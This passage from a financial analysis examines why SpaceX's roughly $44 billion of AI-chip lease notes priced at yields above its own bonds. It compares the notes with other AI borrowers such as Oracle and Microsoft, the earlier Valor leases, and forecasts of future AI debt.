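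Matching the pieces by rank makes more sense. The safer piece then corresponds to the main notes, whose yield rose from 7.75% to 8.26%, and the lowest-rated portion corresponds to the subordinated notes, whose yield rose from 8.3% to roughly 8.7%. On this reading, both yields rose by about half a point, which on $25.2 billion adds $128 million of interest in a full year before repayments. Part of the rise may have come from changes in Treasury yields over the same four weeks.

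Neither match is certain, because the arrangers could have redrawn the pieces before the wider sale. DiMauro and Hoffman expected the safer piece to price within a week, but SpaceX signed a commitment letter instead, and the wider sale came almost a month later. The October figures suggest strongly that the debt was going to be expensive, but they are weak evidence of how much any particular piece moved.

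### Why not sell the bond and buy the notes?

An investor who held SpaceX's 2031 bond in November could have sold it and bought the main lease notes, gaining more than a percentage point of yield. The notes also relied on SpaceX for repayment, but they had the chips as extra security and would repay principal sooner on average. If enough investors had made this swap, the bond's yield would have risen and the notes' yield would have fallen until the gap closed. Any explanation of the gap therefore has to account for why too few investors made the swap.

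**Doubts about the chips** can't explain why the notes yield more than SpaceX's unsecured bond, though 财联社 mentions uncertainty about the chips' lifespan and value as one thing that made the notes hard to assess. Such doubts only weaken the case for a yield below the bond's. Even if an investor expects the chips to be worthless in a default, the vehicle can still claim the unpaid rent from SpaceX alongside the bondholders, so the notes are about as good as the bond and should yield about 7.2%. The months before delivery are a partial exception, because SpaceX owes no quarterly rent on a batch until its lease starts.

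**Doubts about the rating** also don't readily explain the 8.26% yield. An investor who rejects the A3 rating and treats the notes as ordinary SpaceX debt again arrives at 7.2%. Credit risk would justify 8.26% only if the investor believed the notes were worse than SpaceX's unsecured debt, for instance because a court might not enforce the lease as written. Some buyers may have worried about that, but it seems unlikely to explain the extra yield of more than a point, since SpaceX signed the lease itself and gave up its usual defences against paying.

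Early repayment could matter more for the notes than for the bond. Musk said that most of the debt was callable, which could mean the main notes, since they make up 58% of the total. But the make-whole amount makes SpaceX unlikely to refinance, so buyers had little reason to charge much for the risk of early repayment, unless the notes' terms are looser than the lease's.

**The size of the deal** clearly raised SpaceX's borrowing costs, but it also raised yields on the old bonds. Many funds limit how much they hold of any one company. A $10 billion fund with a 1% limit can own $100 million of SpaceX debt, so if it already holds $60 million of the June bonds, it can buy only $40 million of the new notes. Swapping old bonds for new notes should close the yield gap between them, but if many funds sell at once, they get poor prices. Investors also had reason to expect more borrowing. In October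 SpaceX forecast capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter alone, EconoTimes reported.

The notes also entered a crowded part of the market, because large cloud companies had been shortening their borrowing. According to Goldman Sachs figures quoted by 张, short-term bonds made up 30% of those companies' issuance in the first half of the year and 46% since the summer. The Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren, whom 张 also quotes, thought a broad choice of maturities would help investors absorb a deal as large as SpaceX's. Because the leases ran for about five years, the arrangers could offer almost no such choice.

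Ren thought the market had room for more debt. The large cloud companies had sold no high-grade dollar bonds in September, which left investors with cash, and technology companies accounted for only 10.5% of the US corporate bond market, compared with 18% for banks. If she was right, the extra yield was the cost of selling so much debt in a single week.

**Limited resale** better explains the gap itself. A buyer who expects to lose 1% of the price when selling the notes after two years needs about half a point of extra yield each year to break even. A buyer who will hold them to the end needs almost none. The yield has to be high enough to attract the last buyer needed to sell the whole $25.2 billion piece, and that buyer is more likely to be one who plans to resell. Notes repaid in instalments from a single lease are also harder to trade than a standard bond, and if the main bond indices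 exclude them, funds that track those indices have no reason to buy them. However, the June bonds were also restricted to large institutions and foreign buyers, and a very large piece usually trades more easily than a small one.

**An unfamiliar structure** adds to the cost because investors have to read the lease, model the chips and explain both to an investment committee. A fund that can buy an ordinary bond in an afternoon may not bother. "This is a new asset class," said Scott Goodwin, a co-founder of the hedge-fund firm Diameter Capital Partners. In February Apollo had already financed a smaller purchase of chips for SpaceX's use, according to State Street Global Advisors, but that deal raised $3.5 billion, less than a tenth of the November total. Most of the buyers the arrangers needed had therefore probably never owned anything like it.

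Davis Hebert, who leads technology, media and telecoms research at the credit-research firm CreditSights, said clients had serious doubts about how the new deal would go because the June bonds had fallen so far after the sale. He said the wide spread was meant to attract more traditional investors. In June the banks had cut the spread by a quarter of a point, but it widened back by the same amount within days. If that had happened again on this larger deal, SpaceX might have been unable to sell more bonds for some time.

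Hebert's account fits the evidence best. It explains why the notes yielded more than the bond despite having no more credit risk, without assuming that investors thought the rating was badly wrong. In this account, the arrangers paid buyers to take a large and awkward security from a company that had recently cost those buyers money. Limited resale and the unfamiliar structure determined the size of the payment. The 2031 notes carry the same lease and yield only 0.47 percentage points more than the bond, which suggests that the payment for limited resale and the unfamiliar structure alone was closer to half a point than a full point.

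Goodwin expects companies to need about $1.5 trillion to buy AI chips and deals like this one to become more common. If lenders demanded a premium mainly because the deal was unfamiliar, later chip leases with strong tenants should pay a smaller premium over the tenants' own bonds. If the premium stays at one percentage point, lenders probably regard a lease as a weaker promise than a bond.

SpaceX agreed to pay about $1.2 billion more in interest than its bond yield seemed to require. Over the life of the leases, interest on $43.6 billion would come to about $9.0 billion at 8.28%, compared with $7.8 billion at 7.2%. One likely reason SpaceX accepted the higher rate is that it could not have sold another $44 billion of unsecured bonds at 7.2%. If a sale of that size had pushed the yield up by a further 1.1 points, the leases would have cost no more than the bonds. SpaceX may also have valued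 the effect on its reported free cash flow, or on its investment-grade rating, which 财联社 says the structure helps it keep.

### The default rate that would justify the spread

If the main notes' spread of 3.45 percentage points compensated investors only for expected losses, it would equal the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of their money they would lose in a default. Assuming they recovered 40% and lost 60%, the implied default rate is 5.75% a year, or about a one in four chance of default over five years.

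Companies rated single-A default far less often than that. In S&P's long-run records, roughly 0.4% have defaulted within five years, or less than 0.1% a year. The rate implied by the spread is about 70 times higher. It is also well above the default rate for companies rated B, which is well below investment grade. Roughly one in six of those companies have defaulted within five years.

The result depends on the assumed recovery, and in a revealing direction:

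| Share recovered in a default | Default rate implied by 3.45 points |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3% a year |
| 40% | 5.75% a year |
| 60% | 8.6% a year |

The spread probably compensates lenders for things other than default losses. The better the chips protect lenders, the more likely a default would have to be for losses alone to justify the spread. A buyer who trusted the chips as collateral and thought the spread was fair compensation only for those losses would have to believe that SpaceX was about as likely to fail as a company in serious distress.

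SpaceX's own bond gives a rough minimum for how much of the notes' spread pays for something other than default losses. The price of the 2031 notes implies a Treasury yield of 4.77%, so the bond's spread was about 2.4 points, near the top of the range that the average investment-grade yield suggested. Even if that whole spread paid for default losses, it would imply a default rate of about 4% a year, assuming bondholders recovered 40%. The same rate applies to the notes because they depend on the same company. If the chips raised noteholders' recovery to 60%, defaults would cost them 1.6 points a year, leaving 1.8 points of their spread to pay for something else. If the chips were worthless, about one point would be left.

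These are minimums, because the bond's spread compensates investors for more than default. The average BBB bond yielded about one percentage point more than Treasuries in June, which implies a default rate of 1.7% a year at the same recovery rate. Companies with that rating have historically defaulted at around 0.3% a year.

One reason for the difference is that investors care about the size and timing of possible losses as well as the average loss. A fund with $100 million of the main notes earns $3.45 million a year more than it would on Treasuries, but would lose about $60 million if SpaceX defaulted and recoveries were 40%. It can't spread that risk across hundreds of similar companies. The default would probably also come during a slump in AI, when the fund's other technology holdings were falling and its clients were asking for their money back. Losses hurt more at such a time than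 equal gains help in an ordinary year, so investors want more than the average loss in return. They want more still if the notes may be hard to sell in that slump.

Historical default rates are an imperfect guide to SpaceX because they cover hundreds of companies over more than four decades, few of which were spending so much more than they earned on equipment that ages so fast. An investor could reasonably think SpaceX is several times more likely to default than the average BBB company. But even at a default rate of 1% a year, more than three times the historical BBB rate, the expected loss with 40% recovery is only 0.6 points a year, about a sixth of what the main notes paid. The price shows that buyers wanted a lot of compensation, but it is weak evidence that they expected SpaceX to default.

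### Orders and the enlargement

The sellers said investors ordered more notes than were on offer and that strong demand led them to enlarge the deal, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). Reuters carried the same account. Neither report gives the total orders, whereas orders of up to $89 billion for the June bonds were public knowledge within hours.

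"Oversubscribed" means only that orders exceeded the amount for sale, so orders of $45 billion or $150 billion would both qualify. The term also doesn't specify which orders count. If, for example, anchor investors had promised to take $20 billion of a $44 billion deal and everyone else had ordered $30 billion, the cover ratio would be about 1.1 for the whole deal and 1.25 for the part open to bids. Sellers with a very large order book usually have good reason to publish its size, so the lack of a published figure suggests that the cover ratio was lower than in June, though private deals often disclose less.

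The roughly 9% enlargement, from $40.2 billion to about $44 billion, is firmer evidence of demand. The sellers would not have added more than $3 billion of notes without buyers. But sellers can also use surplus orders to lower the yield, as SpaceX's banks did in June. In November the main notes appear to have priced about half a point above October's guidance for the safer piece. There is no public evidence that demand, which was strong at 8.26%, would also have been strong at 7.75%.

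The arrangers made the cautious choice to leave the yield high and sell a little more debt, and SpaceX bears the cost in its rent. They may have learned this caution from June or from another borrower. Ren wrote that execution is everything at SpaceX's size, and cited Paramount Skydance's $52 billion deal to show that orders can vanish overnight when banks cut the spread too far.

### Who promised to buy

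Several of the largest buyers had agreed to take part before the wider sale. EconoTimes reported that funds and accounts managed by BlackRock and Goldman Sachs Asset Management made anchor commitments, as did accounts advised by KKR. Funds and affiliates managed by Apollo and Goldman Sachs provided the financing commitment, which let SpaceX count on the money in October. No public account gives the amount any of them took.

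Pimco, which had considered buying some of the debt in October, may have bought in the open sale, or it may have looked at the terms and declined. A refusal, if confirmed, would be informative because the high spread was meant to attract traditional bond investors such as Pimco.

BlackRock and KKR had time to study the documents and put clients' money into the deal, so the structure probably had no obvious legal flaw. Their anchor commitments also made the sale easier, because other investors could see that a good part of the debt already had buyers.

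The anchors' purchases are weaker evidence about the price. An anchor can ask for a higher yield or better terms in return for committing early, so its purchase shows that it found the final terms acceptable, but not whether it would have paid more. Goldman Sachs coordinated the sale and designed the structure, while funds it manages helped guarantee the money and were among the anchors. Apollo also arranged the deal and committed money to it. An arranger that only sells debt wants a yield low enough to please the borrower and high enough to attract enough buyers, but one whose own funds are lending benefits from a higher yield.

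That overlap does not make 8.26% an artificial price, because SpaceX could have refused it and outside investors were free to bid less. But the commitments from Apollo and Goldman Sachs funds should carry little weight as independent judgements, and those from BlackRock and KKR considerably more. The open part of the sale would be the best evidence if its size and orders were known.

Apollo said the structure was designed to protect investors against losses. Buyers evidently liked this protection, yet they still received a higher yield than SpaceX's unprotected bondholders.

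### After the sale

No trading prices for the lease notes had become public by early December. Notes that large institutions buy to hold may rarely trade, and when they do, dealers and their clients often keep the prices private.

Trading would help show whether the notes had been sold at a higher yield than necessary. If the main notes' yield fell to 7.75%, the rate reported in October for the safer piece, their price would rise by a little over 1%, or roughly $300 million across the $25.2 billion. That would suggest the arrangers had paid more than they needed to. If the yield rose instead, as it did on the June bonds within days, it would mean that even a spread of 3.45 points had not attracted enough buyers who intended to hold the notes.

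## How the price compares with other AI borrowers

By November 2026 investors were charging nearly every large AI borrower more than they had in the summer, so SpaceX would have paid more even if lenders' opinion of it hadn't worsened. But the whole premium on AI debt, including the part already there in the summer, explains only about a quarter of the extra spread that the main lease notes paid over ordinary corporate bonds.

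### The repricing of AI debt

In September, bonds from AI-related companies paid about 1.15 percentage points more than Treasuries, against 0.78 for the whole investment-grade market, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*. On 5 November, investment-grade AI bonds paid 1.48 points more than Treasuries and the rest of the market 0.77, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). The premium for AI had therefore grown from 0.37 to 0.71 points in about six weeks, while other companies' spreads over Treasuries hardly changed. Those spreads were still in the high 0.70s at the end of November, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Brill (2026), who heads North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco.

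The two AI figures come from different banks, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, whose lists of AI companies may differ. The second figure also dates from the day US shares lost a record amount of market value after the midterm elections, so AI spreads may have been unusually wide. But spreads on individual bonds also widened. In October the spread on a 2057 bond from Microsoft, which has the highest possible credit rating, widened by about 0.15 percentage points to 0.74, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026).

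Credit-default swaps insure against a company's default. This insurance cost 1.16% of the insured amount a year for Meta and about 2.75% for Oracle, according to Bloomberg figures from 29 October relayed in InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Three weeks earlier, it had cost 1.94% for SpaceX, well below Oracle's price.

A higher swap price doesn't necessarily mean investors think a default is more likely, because the price also rises when many lenders want to hedge at once. In mid-October, investors were buying up swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle, according to *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026).

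Bond managers mostly blamed the amount of new debt. The managers KSL quotes did not expect the large AI companies to default but could not tell how much more the companies would borrow. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said some AA-rated AI borrowers were paying spreads closer to those of BBB-rated companies. Outside AI, lenders were competing for bonds. The insurance broker Aon drew $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion sale in September, and analysts said the spread on its 30-year bond fell by 0.35 percentage points during the sale.

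Two of the managers' complaints apply closely to SpaceX. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said some institutions were nearing their limits on exposure to a single company once they counted debt from related financing vehicles. Such investors must count the lease notes as SpaceX debt, even though Saturn Funding Trust issued them. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said surprise borrowing months after a previous sale can undermine confidence and make later deals more expensive for the borrower. SpaceX's October request came fifteen weeks after the June bonds.

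### What other AI borrowers paid

| Date (2026) | Borrower | Rating | Size | Spread (percentage points) | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Valor fund, for chips leased to SpaceX | not public | $3.5 billion | not public | private loan |
| March | Amazon | AA tier | $37 billion | – | 3.2 |
| June | SpaceX | BBB tier | $25 billion | 1.40 (10 years) | 2.9 |
| July | Amazon | AA tier | $25 billion | – | 2.5 |
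| 29 October | Microsoft | AAA | $25 billion | 0.45 (5 years), 0.65 (10 years) | more than 4 |
| 2 November | Oracle | Baa2, BBB-, BBB | $10 billion | about 3.6 (20 years, opening offer) | not public |
| 19 November | Main lease notes, for SpaceX | A3, A- | $25.2 billion | 3.45 | not public |

*The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) gives both of Amazon's cover ratios and a calculation by Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo. By Slok's count, investors ordered nearly five times the hyperscaler bonds on offer in February but less than twice the amount on offer in July. The ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point over the same months. Slok's July figure is lower than Amazon's ratio for that month, so he must have included weaker sales or counted orders at a different stage.

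Slok concluded that investors might need wider spreads to absorb more hyperscaler debt. His employer, Apollo, lends to AI companies and would profit from wider spreads. But the fall in Amazon's ratio supports his conclusion, because Amazon was selling a third less debt than in March.

The decline did not continue for every borrower. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October sale attracted orders for more than four times the amount on offer. That implies more than $100 billion in orders. The opening price helped, because banks first offered Microsoft's 40-year bond at a yield up to 1.35 percentage points above Treasuries, about the same as comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings. A cover ratio measures demand at the price on offer, so a cautious opening price can produce a large order book even when investors are nervous.

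The spreads in the table are hard to compare directly, partly because lenders usually charge more for longer loans. Microsoft, for example, paid 0.45 points for five years and 0.95 for 30 years. Comparing Oracle's 20-year spread with that of a five-year lease therefore makes Oracle's borrowing look more expensive than it was.

The ratings are also hard to compare. Microsoft's and Oracle's ratings apply to those companies' ordinary promises to repay, while the lease notes' A3 rating also reflects what lenders might recover from the chips. In addition, part of the lease notes' yield compensates investors for an unfamiliar structure and a limited resale market.

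### Oracle as the closest match

Oracle resembles SpaceX more than the other companies in the table do. All three large agencies rate it in the BBB tier, and S&P's BBB- is only one step above junk, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026). Oracle also spends more cash than it earns. Its operations brought in $32 billion in the financial year to May, but free cash flow after investment was minus $23.7 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. In July GlobalCapital predicted "wince-making financing costs" for both Oracle and SpaceX if they returned to the market before their spreads recovered, and both returned in November.

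Oracle's new notes carry coupons of 7.000% to 8.650% and fall due between 2029 and 2046, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文完成100亿美元票据定价* (2026). The 2029 notes presumably carry the lowest coupon and the 2046 notes the highest. Microsoft's sale four days earlier implies Treasury yields of about 4.75% for five years and 5.30% for 30 years. On those figures, Oracle's 20-year notes paid roughly 3.35 percentage points more than Treasuries, so the banks had probably cut the spread slightly from the 3.6 points first offered.

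The 2029 notes are a better comparison with SpaceX's five-year bond. If the three-year Treasury yielded no more than the five-year one, Oracle paid at least 2.25 percentage points over Treasuries to borrow for about three years. SpaceX's 2031 bond had a spread of about 2.4 points in late November, with almost five years left. Lenders usually charge more to lend for two more years, so these spreads suggest, as the swap prices do, that they regarded SpaceX's unsecured debt as no riskier than Oracle's, and perhaps slightly safer.

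The lease notes look like expensive borrowing compared with Oracle's 2029 notes. Moody's rates the main lease notes two notches above Oracle, yet they yielded 8.26%, about 1.25 percentage points more than the Oracle notes. The two have similar terms if SpaceX's rent repays the lease notes in instalments, because the average dollar would then stay on loan for about three years from November, including the wait for delivery.

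Part of that gap may come from the fall in technology shares between the two sales. However, the gap is close to the 1.06 points that the lease notes yielded above SpaceX's own bond in the same month. Both comparisons suggest that SpaceX paid roughly a percentage point extra because of how it borrowed and how much.

Selling shares helped Oracle keep its bond sale small. The share sale raised another $10 billion, Reuters' *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reported that the shares sold for $116 each, 11.2% below their last closing price before the sale. At that closing price, they would have been worth about $1.3 billion more. Oracle's coupons therefore don't reflect the full cost of raising the $20 billion, and lenders may have accepted lower yields because the new shares gave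 the company more cash.

### How much of the price was about SpaceX

A rough way to split the price is to start with ordinary investment-grade bonds and move step by step towards the lease notes.

| Debt | Spread over Treasuries (percentage points) | Increase from the row above | Yearly cost of the increase on $25.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds outside AI | 0.77 | – | – |
| Investment-grade AI bonds | 1.48 | 0.71 | $179 million |
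| SpaceX's 2031 bond | about 2.4 | about 0.9 | about $230 million |
| Main lease notes | 3.45 | about 1.05 | about $265 million |

The main lease notes paid 2.68 percentage points more than ordinary investment-grade bonds. Of that, 0.71 points came from investors' general caution about AI debt, about 0.9 from SpaceX's position among AI borrowers, and about 1.05 from the lease deal itself.

The 0.9-point gap between SpaceX and the AI average overstates any dislike of SpaceX in particular, because Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft borrow heavily and their much stronger credit pulls the average down. In June SpaceX's ten-year bond already paid about 0.4 points more than other BBB debt, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026). Oracle, with similar ratings and a similar cash problem, paid about as much as SpaceX in November. Most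 of the gap therefore seems to reflect SpaceX's position as a weaker AI borrower that still needs a great deal of money. A small part may reflect Musk's control or the company's short record, but these figures can't isolate it.

The last step comes from SpaceX's choice of the deal's size and form. The vehicle's $32 billion of bonds exceeded Paramount Skydance's $30 billion investment-grade sale, which Atkins describes as the largest since Amazon's in March. Amazon could sell $37 billion because it has a higher rating and a long history with bond investors. SpaceX had neither, and investors also had to learn a new structure.

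Brill writes that lenders to AI projects increasingly want faster repayment, completed projects, stronger leases and more collateral. The SpaceX deal only partly met the demand for completed projects, because the chips had yet to arrive, but it offered quick repayment, a lease that SpaceX can't easily escape and a 15% upfront payment. Without these protections, the borrowing might have been even more expensive.

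### The earlier leases with Valor

SpaceX had previously leased chips from funds run by Valor Equity Partners. That financing had reached $13.3 billion by the end of June 2026, a little under a third of the $43.6 billion investors are providing for the new lease.

In the February 2026 deal, Apollo lent $3.5 billion of the $5.4 billion that a Valor fund paid for the chips. Other investors in the fund provided the rest and would absorb any losses first.

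Antonio Gracias, who founded Valor, is a director of SpaceX. That makes the leases related-party deals, in which someone with influence over one side has an interest in the other. Their price may be fair, but it is weaker evidence of what an independent lender would have charged, because a director's firm might accept less than the market rate to help the company, or charge more.

The implied cost of the Valor leases is at least 9.8% a year, compared with an average of 8.28% on the new lease. On $43.6 billion, that difference would save SpaceX about $1.7 billion in interest over the life of the leases.

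The two rates aren't fully comparable, however, because Valor's investors and Apollo together paid for all the chips, while SpaceX itself pays for 15% of the equipment under the new lease. Investors who bear the first losses usually demand the highest return, so SpaceX has taken over the most expensive part of the financing.

The new lease is still cheaper than the February deal after a rough adjustment for the 15% that SpaceX put in itself, but by about 0.9 percentage points instead of 1.5. The February deal cost 9.8% overall. If Apollo's $3.5 billion loan in that deal cost 8.28%, the same as the new lease, the other $1.9 billion would have had to earn about 12.6%. Applying that 12.6% rate to SpaceX's 15% raises the cost of the new financing to about 8.9%.

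Five-year Treasury yields rose from about 4.3% in June to 4.8% in November, so the improvement is larger when measured against Treasuries. If the June yield is a fair guide to the earlier months, the Valor leases cost at least 5.5 percentage points more than Treasuries, while the new lease costs about 3.5 points more. Including a charge for SpaceX's own 15% raises the new figure to about 4.1 points.

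SpaceX got better terms for leasing chips even as lenders became warier of AI debt. Its stock-market listing and investment-grade ratings probably explain much of the improvement, since the Valor leases began before it had them. But SpaceX and Valor are related parties, so SpaceX may have been overpaying. If it was, the lower cost in November reflects a fairer price as well as greater trust from lenders.

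### Had debt markets closed to other companies?

On 25 October Musk wrote that in the previous few weeks debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Stanciuc reported that Musk also said SpaceX would not buy any neoclouds.

Debt markets were open to large technology companies. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others borrowed $67 billion between late October and 5 November, according to a Goldman Sachs report quoted by MarketWatch. Microsoft sold its bonds four days after Musk's post, and Oracle eight days after. These sales don't contradict Musk, because Meta, Microsoft and Oracle all have large businesses besides renting out AI computing, such as Meta's advertising and Oracle's database software.

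A fair test must include companies such as CoreWeave, whose main business is the one Musk described. Investors rushed to insure CoreWeave's debt, which shows that they were worried about it. The company may still have been able to borrow, since lenders often buy such insurance because they hold a company's debt or plan to lend it more. Spreads were widening in September for data-centre operators and chip-related borrowers, according to KSL, which suggests that lenders were still willing to deal with them at a higher price.

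Nvidia's August guarantee for OpenAI's data centres supports a milder version of Musk's claim. Companies with little income outside AI may still get their equipment financed if a stronger company takes some of the risk. A neocloud with a long contract from Microsoft or Meta could likewise borrow against that customer's promise to pay.

Musk was probably right that lenders had become much more selective and that SpaceX's other businesses helped it, but the public evidence does not fully support his "almost entirely." The claim also made his own deal look better, and he posted it before the deal was priced. Even with Starlink, rocket launches and an investment-grade rating, SpaceX paid about 8.3%. A weaker company might have found lenders only at a rate that made its chips unprofitable, which for that company would be much like a closed market.

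### The debt still to come

Buyers of the lease notes also had to consider how much AI debt would later compete with the notes. By 5 November Goldman Sachs had counted $296 billion of hyperscaler debt in 2026, already more than the $250 billion it had forecast for the whole year. It expected another $440 billion in 2027, MarketWatch reported, up from its September forecast of $420 billion. Goldman added that access to the market would probably be uneven and depend heavily on investors' mood.

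Other totals for 2026 differ because they count different things. Atkins counts only senior notes sold in the US market by the five traditional hyperscalers. These came to $182 billion, almost double the 2025 total and more than ten times the 2024 total. Bloomberg's count of more than $313 billion, relayed by InternetUA, also includes data-centre developers.

Bank of America's forecast is more relevant to chip leases. The bank expects AI-related borrowing from credit markets to rise by about 31% in 2027 and peak at $685 billion, with almost all the growth coming from private credit, meaning loans that investment firms negotiate directly with borrowers. The increase is roughly $160 billion, or nearly four times the size of the lease notes. Only some of that money will pay for chips, and the lease notes differ from most private credit because they are rated and some were sold more widely. But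 Apollo, KKR and similar firms would probably provide much of the new money, and they can now use a large SpaceX deal as a model.

These forecasts may prove too high. Oliver Chambers of Clark Capital told MarketWatch that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would probably slow AI borrowing without changing how many data centres are eventually built. The forecasts may instead prove too low, since AI companies borrowed much more in 2026 than Goldman had expected.

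Brill expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to hit a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. If so, their need to borrow could begin to fall in 2028. Until then, Invesco is holding back money because it expects AI debt to become cheaper, so its managers have an interest in saying that yields should rise. But if many funds wait, a borrower that needs $44 billion at once, as SpaceX did in November, has to pay them enough to stop waiting.

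The Bank of England warned in late November that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported, and said these features make stress in one area more likely to spread. The warning was about AI finance as a whole, but the SpaceX deal has some of the same features. Nvidia owns SpaceX shares and makes the chips, while Apollo arranged the debt and committed money from its own funds. A slump in demand for AI computing could reduce SpaceX's income, the resale value of its chips and Nvidia's sales at the same time.
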